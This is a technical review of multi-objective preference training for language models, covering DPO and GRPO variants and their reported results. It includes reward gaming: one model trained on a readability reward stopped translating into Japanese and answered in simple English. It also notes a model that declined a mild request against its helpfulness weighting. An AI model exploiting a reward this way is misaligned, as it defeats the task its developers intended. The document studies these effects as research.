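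In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let experts label two options as incomparable, as well as rank them or call them equal. Pairs that an expert cannot decide on are usually discarded. Their extension of the Bradley–Terry model learns a separate score for each objective, and the "incomparable" label becomes more likely as the gaps on different objectives diverge. The extended model can therefore distinguish the reckless answer and the refusal, which differ greatly, from two identical answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model with equal weights predicts an even split in both cases. But the extra label makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss, so training can settle on a poor fit.

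Continuity rules out strict priorities, such as always putting safety first and using helpfulness only to break ties. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites this kind of ordering as one that a single number cannot represent. However, when individual responses have whole-number safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 10, the single number 11 × safety + helpfulness ranks them in this order.

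The formula does not enforce strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a policy gains 10 points of helpfulness but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point of safety. Its average score rises by almost 10, although strict priority forbids the exchange. With a larger multiplier, the same problem arises at smaller risks. But strict priority is hard to defend in such cases, because it rules out any benefit, however large, that adds even the slightest risk.

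Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. It rules out preferring an even mixture of two equally good answers to either answer alone. Without a KL penalty, some single response always achieves the highest average reward, so no reward makes a mixture the only best policy. With the penalty, any mixture of responses that the reference policy can produce is optimal for some reward, which DPO's implicit-reward formula gives. But the same reward would give a different mixture with a different reference policy, so it does not describe the goal on its own.

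A developer can instead recalculate the reward during training. If the goal is to raise the lower of the two averages, the reward should be whichever score currently has the lower average. For a policy that averages 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, that is the safety score. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO to goals that depend on the whole policy, such as the quality of the best of several sampled responses. The paper proves that training converges for smooth goals where a mixture of two policies is always worth at least the corresponding average of their values. The proof treats training as a search over policies, so it does not cover the harder search over a network's parameters.

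### The debate over scalar reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the best-known defence of a single, or scalar, reward in *Reward is enough*. They propose that maximising reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that only minimises hunger, for example, still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. They add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk, and that a general method for maximising it would also solve more specialised problems. Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had said more bluntly in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

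Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also repeat the objection that weighted sums miss some compromises. They add that although evolution selects only for reproductive success, animals have separate systems for needs such as hunger and pain, partly because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. They argue that an agent that sees each reward separately can learn about other trade-offs while pursuing its current one, and so adapt quickly when its goals change.

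The objection to weighted sums has limited force, because policies can mix responses and developers can use nonlinear scores. The biological evidence shows that evolution produced several signals, but it doesn't show that one combined signal couldn't have guided the same behaviour. The argument about adaptation is more convincing. Under the lower-score rule, a reward of 0.4 could mean 0.4 on both objectives, or 0.4 on one and 1 on the other. An agent that saw only the combined number couldn't tell which, so it would have little information for adjusting its behaviour if the trade-off changed.

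Silver and colleagues could accept this and keep their main claim, which is about how abilities arise. They explicitly separate that claim from the reward hypothesis, and a reward could be enough to produce intelligence without being a good statement of what people want.

### A Pareto front does not choose

Keeping the objectives separate postpones the choice between them. All three wasp answers are on the Pareto front of single responses, and the front does not rank them. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, therefore treats Pareto optimality as a way to filter options, not to choose among them. Roijers and colleagues assume that anyone who selects one policy from the front is applying a utility function, even if only in their head.

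Özer and Wolfert (2026) argue in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* that the filter can also remove the best option. Suppose an engineer makes brevity an objective, so that fewer words always count as better, but readers want about 200 words. A 50-word answer then dominates an equally accurate 200-word answer, and the filter removes the one readers want before the final choice. Rewarding length instead would favour the longest answer.

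Özer and Wolfert constructed six design problems with two measures each and tried every combination of maximising and minimising them. In three of the problems, the option with the highest combined preference was not on any of the resulting Pareto fronts. Two of these involved one person who wanted a moderate amount of something. In the third, two people shared a target value on one measure but wanted opposite things on the other, and their combined preference peaked in the middle.

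The examples show that raw measurements can make poor objectives, but they are a weaker argument against Pareto fronts in general. If the objectives were each person's satisfaction with each measure, the option with the highest weighted total would be on the front as long as every weight was positive.

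## Training DPO on several objectives

A DPO label records only which of two responses was preferred. A developer who cares about both helpfulness and harmlessness can collect a separate label for each, but has to fit two sets of labels into a method built for one. The simplest way is to mix the two sets. More elaborate methods calculate a separate gradient for each objective and look for a model update that improves them all.

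### Pooling the labels

Suppose a preference pair about the wasps' nest consists of A, full instructions without warnings, and B, a refusal. A labeller judging helpfulness chooses A and a labeller judging harmlessness chooses B, so the pair enters the pooled dataset twice with opposite labels. If h is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, the two copies contribute

loss = −log σ(h) − log σ(−h)

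Raising h lowers the helpfulness term and raises the harmlessness term, so their gradients always point in opposite directions. At the start of training, h is zero and the two gradients are equally strong, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair.

When helpfulness labels favour response A and harmlessness labels favour response B, three helpfulness labels for every harmlessness label look to DPO like a 75 per cent majority for A. A low β can then make the trained model almost certain to produce A rather than B. The balance between the objectives therefore depends on how many labels each has, even if the developer collected more helpfulness labels only because they were cheaper.

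Loss weighting makes this choice explicit by multiplying each objective's loss by a weight. But it averages the labellers' choices, not the rewards behind them. Suppose response A's reward is 6 higher than B's on helpfulness and 2 lower on harmlessness, and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum of the rewards favours A by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers prefer A in 99.8 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 11.9 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, for a weighted average of 47 per cent. DPO would move the policy towards B, because a larger reward lead barely changes the share of labels once they are nearly unanimous.

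### How often the labels conflict

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* reports that at least two objectives disagree on 12 per cent of HelpSteer pairs when there are three objectives and 18 per cent when there are five, compared with 54 per cent for the two objectives in BeaverTails. These rates depend heavily on how researchers define the objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and length conflict in 23 per cent of HelpSteer pairs if longer responses count as better, and in 77 per cent if shorter ones do.

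*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* tested the effect of conflicts by comparing training sets of equal size in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the preference pairs conflicted. The trade-offs between objectives got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose. One of the methods tested, DPO soups, trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters. When 90 per cent of the pairs conflicted, its results were close to those of the original model.

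That result probably occurs because averaging two models that have moved in nearly opposite directions gives a model close to the starting point. Contradictory labels during training cannot explain it, because each of the separate models was trained on labels for only one objective. Pairs without conflicts are also easier to train on, since a model that learns to be helpful from them learns to be harmless at the same time. However, removing conflicts narrowed the range of trade-offs that different weights could reach.

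The paper's remedy, SIPO, adds a third response that beats both originals on both objectives. The model drafts candidates, criticises and revises them, and keeps those that models already trained with DPO score above both originals. Further training then favours the new response over each original, which removes the contradiction. On BeaverTails, SIPO raised average reward-model scores by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

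However, the new BeaverTails responses were on average slightly less helpful than the originals that had won on helpfulness, so some of them did not beat both originals. Sometimes no response can. It would be hard to write an answer about wasps that is both more helpful than full instructions and safer than a refusal.

### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, propose multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which combines rewards instead of labels. It relies on the same relation between a reward and its best policy as DPO. If w is the weight on helpfulness, the best policy for the weighted sum satisfies

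r̂_A − r̂_B = w · (helpfulness gap) + (1 − w) · (harmlessness gap)

Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A judged more helpful) = σ( [ (r̂_A − r̂_B) − (1 − w) · m ] / w )

The margin m is the harmlessness reward of A minus that of B, both taken from a separate reward model. Training then uses only the helpfulness labels. In the example above, m is −2 and the labels imply a helpfulness gap of 6. The formula therefore fits when the implicit rewards differ by 1.2, which is the weighted sum that pooling did not produce.

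MODPO is therefore less simple than DPO, because it needs a reward model for every objective except one. These reward models do not depend on w, so a developer can train them once and reuse them. The developer must still train a new language model for each value of w, unless they use one of the methods for choosing the balance between objectives after training.

When w is 1, MODPO is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, and lower values shift the policy towards harmlessness. In theory, each weight gives the same policy as RLHF on the same weighted sum of rewards. But a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. For example, doubling every harmlessness score at w = 0.5 has the same effect as changing w to one third and cutting β by a third. MODPO also has DPO's problem with unanimous labels, which the margin does not fix.

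Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on BeaverTails and on answering questions from a supplied text. In a controlled BeaverTails test, they used the same two existing reward models to label the data and score the results. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of RLHF with weighted rewards, and better than those of DPO soups or loss weighting. Training one MODPO model on the safety task took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. These results are good evidence that MODPO reaches the target it is given, and in less GPU time than RLHF. The experiments did not test whether a weighted sum is the right target, and Zhou and colleagues list that assumption among the method's limitations.

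### Looking for a step that helps every objective

Another group of methods keeps a separate DPO loss for each objective and combines the gradients at every step. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for the helpfulness loss and (−1, 1) for the harmlessness loss. Their average is (1.5, 1). A small step against the average lowers the helpfulness loss by 7 times the step size but raises the harmlessness loss by 0.5 times the step size.

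The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the vector is (0, 1). A step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by the step size. That opposite direction is a common descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it improves every objective.

MGDA stops when the shortest vector has length zero, because the model is then at a Pareto-critical point, where no small step can improve every objective. If the labels disagreed on every pair in the dataset, the starting model would already be Pareto-critical, and MGDA would never change it. So at the start of training, any common improvement has to come from pairs on which the labels agree.

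Many very different models can be Pareto-critical, including one that refuses nearly everything, and which model MGDA reaches depends on where it starts. If people would accept a less helpful model in exchange for a safer one, a rule against worsening any objective can prevent that change.

### Adding the developer's weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, try to avoid harmful steps while still following chosen weights. Their method, RACO, adapts an earlier algorithm called conflict-averse gradient descent. The update is

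g + c · ‖g‖ · u

where g is the weighted sum of the gradients, ‖g‖ is its length, and u is a correction of length 1 that favours objectives the step would otherwise neglect. The constant c is below 1, so the correction is always shorter than g. The correction is itself a mixture of the objectives' gradients. RACO caps each objective's coefficient in that mixture at its chosen weight, so that an objective with little weight cannot dominate. Chen and colleagues call this clipping.

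With exact gradients and small enough steps, RACO can provably settle only where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and the same is true of ordinary loss weighting. The proof uses only the fact that the correction is shorter than g, so it would also work for a correction in a random direction. Any advantage over ordinary weighting must come from the path RACO takes, which may be faster or lead to a better one of several such points.

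The paper illustrates a drawback of clipping with a toy example in which two completely opposed objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The table gives the losses after 100 steps.

| Method | Loss on the 5% objective | Loss on the 95% objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Loss weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without clipping | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
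| Correction with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Clipping reduces the weighted loss faster than the unclipped correction, but it harms the minor objective more. On the first step, the unclipped correction improved both objectives, while the clipped one made the minor objective worse.

For a larger test, Chen and colleagues used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. People had labelled the pairs for quality, and the shorter summary was labelled better for brevity. The two labels favoured different summaries in 60 per cent of the pairs. The researchers compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, which balances the objectives without reward models. With 80 per cent of the weight on quality, all three methods improved the quality of summaries from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only RACO also improved brevity.

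The test measured how strongly the model favoured the winning summary in each of 2,000 held-out pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a pair's quality and brevity labels disagree, its two scores add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. If both averages rise, the net gain comes entirely from pairs on which the labels agree. RACO's result is a real improvement, but it shows better learning on the pairs without conflict.

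Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion parameters on BeaverTails, and used GPT-5.1 to compare their answers. RACO's win rate against the other two methods ranged from 43 to 79 per cent, and was above 50 per cent in 18 of 24 comparisons. The percentages are consistent with about 166 judgements per comparison, so a win rate between roughly 42 and 58 per cent could be due to chance. Eleven of the 24 win rates are above that range and none are below it.

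The judge's instructions put harmlessness first, whatever the training weights. RACO's average win rate was highest, at about 62 per cent, when helpfulness had 80 per cent of the weight. A method that ignored that weight and gave cautious answers could also do well by this standard. In one example, when a user asked for slang terms for adult films, the models trained with AMoPO and loss weighting listed some, while RACO's model declined and discussed film criticism. Chen and colleagues count this in RACO's favour, although their chosen weights put helpfulness first.

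### Allowing for how far each objective has to go

MGDA tends to give more weight to objectives with small gradients, as in the example, where the shorter gradient got a weight of 0.8. An objective that is almost fully learned also has a small gradient, so it can get nearly all the weight and bring training to a halt. Some methods rescale every gradient to the same length, but they then treat an almost fully learned objective the same as one that has barely improved.

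*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each objective's gradient by its loss before calculating the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. An objective with a large remaining loss and a small gradient gets more weight, on the assumption that it has more room to improve.

This change removes the guarantee of a common descent direction. If the helpfulness loss in the earlier example were three times the harmlessness loss, the weights would be about 0.51 and 0.49, and the step would raise the harmlessness loss, as the plain average does. When the losses are equal, as they are at the start of DPO training, the method gives the same direction as MGDA.

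In a toy problem with two parameters, MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights, and ordinary MGDA never reached it. Both objectives had the same optimum, so the problem tested how quickly the methods converge but not how they trade one objective off against another.

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, in which every prompt has four responses, each scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the highest-scoring response in the dataset. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage for a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion.

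| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| DPO on the sum of the four scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Separate losses, equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled came first on both models, but its lead over equal weights was only 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. On individual objectives, it led by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested for statistical significance only against the starting models. With about 15,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points for each overall figure, so the advantage over equal weights is uncertain.

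The dataset also contains little conflict between objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness conflicts with each of the other three objectives in only 16 to 19 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains with more strongly opposed objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test such objectives.

The method is presented as a fairer way to treat objectives that are hard to learn or that few labellers prioritise. One advantage of MGDA is that adding an exact copy of an objective does not change the update direction, whereas equal weights would count that objective twice. This matters when a list includes near-duplicates such as honesty and truthfulness. But MGDA also protects an objective that hardly anyone values, such as brevity when readers would accept longer answers.

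### Scores from reward models and AI judges

These studies used reward models or language models such as GPT-4o, rather than people, to rate the trained models' answers. The Reddit test instead used held-out labels and did not evaluate newly generated text.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained 7-billion-parameter MODPO models on seven pairs of objectives and scored their answers with the ArmoRM reward model. On HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness both improved at every weight. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, for example, helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and correctness from 0.64 to 0.71. No weight improved both helpfulness and brevity, as that pair's high conflict rate would suggest.

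On UltraFeedback, however, each model was trained on helpfulness and one other objective (honesty, truthfulness or following instructions), and every model scored worse than the reference model on that other objective. The low conflict rates did not predict this. The models had begun to write long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a limit on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, more than the gains on HelpSteer. The new answers may have been better, or ArmoRM may simply give repetitive text lower scores. Either way, much of the apparent conflict between objectives depended on how the models generated their text.

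## Training GRPO on several rewards

GRPO needs one advantage for each response, so a developer with several objectives has to combine their scores somewhere in the calculation. Developers usually add the rewards, often with weights, and normalise the total within the group as they would a single reward. Shen and colleagues describe several large models trained this way, including Kimi k1.5, whose reward included automatic checks, learned reward models and a weighted bonus for length.

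This default has two documented faults. The reward that varies most can dominate training, and responses of very different quality can get the same advantage.

### When one reward varies more than another

A reward can affect the advantages only if it differs between responses in the same group. If every response scores about 95 out of 100 for safety, the safety score contributes almost nothing. A helpfulness score that ranges from 2 to 8 out of 10 may then determine the advantages almost entirely, despite its smaller scale.

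Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express this as a theorem about very large groups. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward, X_i is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. For uncorrelated rewards, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i / σ. Suppose two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.10, so the correlations are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. The two rewards have equal weights on paper, but the second accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in the advantages.

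Conflict between the rewards makes this worse. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the smaller reward's correlation with the advantage falls to −0.33, so training tends to discourage responses that score well on it.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it has the same correlations, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number cannot change which reward dominates. A similar imbalance appeared in speech synthesis. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports that without rescaling, the score for audio quality, which varied more, rose faster than the score for similarity to the target speaker. The method therefore rescales both scores.

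Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each of the K rewards separately before adding them:

A = (r_1 − mean(r_1)) / std(r_1) + … + (r_K − mean(r_K)) / std(r_K)

If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. In the example with conflict, both correlations are 0.5. Changing one reward from a ten-point scale to a hundred-point scale no longer makes a difference.

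### A model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared each model's translations from before and after training. The table gives both rewards for the Llama model and the win rates for all three.

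| Method | Llama, accuracy | Llama, readability | Llama, win rate | Sarashina, win rate | Qwen, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 66.0% | 53.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 76.8% | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. The readability measure penalised difficult Japanese words, and the Llama model eventually avoided them by answering in simple English. One of its English answers scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

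The English answer has the higher total, 1.56 against 1.09. GRPO also has the highest average total on all three models. On the Llama model, the two scores add up to 1.50 after GRPO, compared with 1.35 after MO-GRPO. GRPO therefore raised the sum it was trained to maximise, but that sum was a poor measure of translation quality, partly because neither reward properly penalised an answer in the wrong language.

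Two further tests support this reading. When the Llama model translated into Chinese, 14.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for text in the wrong language. With this penalty, only 1.2 per cent of outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 per cent.

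The other test rescaled each reward using a fixed mean and standard deviation measured on older translation data. This also prevented the problem, with results only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Putting the rewards on a sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than recalculating that scale for every group. A drawback of fixed statistics is that scores vary between kinds of text, such as news and social media posts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) still prefers them for a medical model, arguing that constantly updated statistics fluctuate too much early in training.

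### Different totals, identical advantages

Liu and colleagues use an example with two responses and two rewards to show how distinctions are lost. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages under three rules, calculated with their formula for the standard deviation, which divides by G − 1.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | Each reward normalised separately |
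|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 1, from different rewards | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In a group of two responses where one earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantage of a response that earns both.

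Liu and colleagues call their version group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It computes the same sum as MO-GRPO, then divides it by its standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. This division keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards, and some training runs failed to converge without it. In the same field, GDPO can also stand for group distributional preference optimisation, and GRPO for group robust preference optimisation.

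The last row of the table shows the case where the rewards really conflict. In a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues give the example of an accurate but wordy response and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can treat as equally good. GDPO does the same if these are the only two responses in the group. When three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, GDPO's advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added. They cancel whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives the three responses non-zero advantages, but this is true only for each reward separately.

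Most larger groups are less symmetrical. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same weighted sum, while separate normalisation generally can. Suppose four answers to the question about the wasps' nest can earn one point for warning about stings and another for being short:

| Answer | Warning | Short | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate normalisation |
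|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

(These figures divide by G rather than G − 1.) Separate normalisation ranks the answer with the warning higher, but only because warnings are rarer than short answers in this group. If two answers had warnings and one was short, the short answer would rank higher. A developer who values the two qualities equally has no reason to want either result, so GRPO's tie is correct in this case.

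GRPO's failure to distinguish earning one reward from earning both is a more serious fault, but omitting the division by the standard deviation also fixes it. Liu and colleagues object that this produces far fewer distinct advantages than GDPO in larger groups, which is a weak argument because more distinct values are not necessarily better. Their experiment with a model trained to call external software tools is more persuasive. It used one reward for correct calls and another for the required format, and without the division, the model never learned the format. The scale fault may explain this, because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

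### Where GDPO does better and where it does not

In the same tool-calling task, GDPO beat ordinary GRPO at both model sizes, averaged over five runs. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. For the model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 40.9 per cent with GDPO and 39.2 per cent with GRPO, and the share in the correct format was 82.2 per cent with GDPO and 81.6 per cent with GRPO.

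For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult American competition exam, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
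| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both GRPO and GDPO left every model less accurate on AIME than it was before training. GDPO scored 6.3 points higher than GRPO on the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, because it lost less accuracy. With GDPO, that model stayed almost as accurate as before while writing far shorter answers. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of 15 comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four. It kept more responses within the length limit in all 15.

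Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on coding tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model and four benchmarks. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, and GDPO's remaining advantages were fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. Adding the third reward also slightly lowered GDPO's pass rates on all four benchmarks, by 3.3 points on one of them. A drop like this is expected from a method that gives every reward equal influence, although a single experiment cannot establish the cause.

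Later comparisons by other groups have had mixed results. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO in tool calling, where the smaller model's outputs had the correct format 97 per cent of the time with GDPO and 81 per cent with GRPO. In mathematics, however, GDPO was 0.8 to 1.4 points less accurate than GRPO on all three models after 50 training steps. Liu and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and GRPO's accuracy on the smallest model began to decline after about 400, so part of GDPO's advantage may come from its stability late in training.

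Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, used seven rewards to train coding models of four sizes. The average pass rates of GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. The gap was wider in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average accuracy fell from 47.8 per cent before training to 33.2 after GRPO and 42.6 after GDPO. Both papers propose competing methods, so the researchers had little incentive to find the best settings for GDPO. Still, the results suggest that its benefit depends heavily on the task.

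### The weighting that separate normalisation imposes

Adding raw rewards gives more influence to those with larger scales. Normalising each reward separately removes this effect, but gives equal influence to every reward that varies within a group, however small or unimportant the differences are.

When each reward is normalised separately and weighted equally, the advantages for two responses depend only on which response each reward scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety, and another scores 0.10 and 0.92. Each answer wins on one reward, so the advantages cancel and the model learns nothing, although nearly everyone would choose the first answer. Adding the raw scores would have favoured it strongly. On another prompt, with more responses and a wider spread of safety scores, the same 0.02 gap might count for very little.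 The trade-off between the objectives therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and training does not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

Dividing by a small spread also amplifies noise, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for GRPO. Normalising each reward separately makes this more likely, since any one of the rewards may barely vary. In other cases, rescaling reduces the effect of noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested a toy problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards, which on average were highest for the same actions but contained very different amounts of noise. MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO because it reduced the influence of the noisiest reward. A reward's spread can come from real differences or from noise, and dividing by it scales down both.

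Giving opposed rewards equal influence can also leave both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow instructions with two such rewards: a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a score for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36, while MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but they acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when one objective has priority, such as safety over style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

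The influence is equal only within groups where a reward varies, and Zheng and colleagues point out that some rewards vary in far fewer groups than others. For a reward of 0 or 1 that a fraction p of responses earn, the chance that a group of size G contains both scores is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of 16, a reward varies within almost all groups when half of all responses earn it, but within only 15 per cent of groups when 99 per cent of responses do. A reward that nearly every response earns therefore loses most of its influence over the batch as a whole. Zheng and colleagues' method, DARA, compensates by giving extra weight to rewards that vary in few groups.

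Wang and colleagues show that GDPO can have the opposite problem, ranking a less correct response above a more correct one because of a small difference in format, even when the model has almost mastered the format. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close that reward's average is to its maximum and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as s rises.

The two corrections shift weight in opposite directions. Suppose 99 per cent of responses are short enough and half are correct. With groups of 16, DARA's basic formula would make the weight on length about 2.6 times the weight on correctness, while SA-MRPO with γ at 0.75 would make it about one-nineteenth of the weight on correctness. Each method did well on the objective it weights more heavily. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the two versions of DARA reached 99 per cent compliance with a length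 limit in 59 and 66 steps, compared with 111 for GDPO. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, SA-MRPO's average accuracy was 49.9 per cent, compared with 42.6 for GDPO, but its average response was 856 tokens long, compared with 487. The choice between them depends on whether fixing the last few overlong answers matters more than getting additional correct ones, which reward statistics cannot determine.

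### Reward weights or conditions

The obvious way to prioritise one reward over another is to change their weights. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25. They also tried a conditioned reward, given for a short response only if the answer is correct. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the share of overlong responses in brackets. Before training, average accuracy was 68.0 per cent, and 54.2 per cent of responses were overlong.

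| Weight on length | GRPO, ordinary reward | GDPO, ordinary reward | GRPO, conditioned reward | GDPO, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| 0.75 | 67.8% (1.0%) | 68.7% (0.5%) | 70.0% (14.6%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
| 0.5 | 68.7% (0.9%) | 68.6% (0.5%) | 70.4% (17.1%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

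With the ordinary reward, halving the weight on length hardly changed anything. The share of overlong responses clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25, and even then it remained close to 2 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain that the model maximises the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. A response that is both short and correct has the highest total at every weight, so the weight matters mainly on problems where the model cannot achieve both. AIME has many such problems, and the effect was largest there. Lowering the weight to 0.25 raised GDPO's share of overlong responses on AIME from 0.2 to 3.9 per cent.

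With equal weights, the ordinary sum gives one point each to a long correct answer and a short wrong one. Making the length reward conditional on correctness takes away the wrong answer's point, so the correct answer ranks higher. On AIME, this nonlinear reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the starting model's 55.4, while 12.3 per cent of responses were overlong. Under this reward, each reduction in the length weight also led to more overlong responses, as intended.

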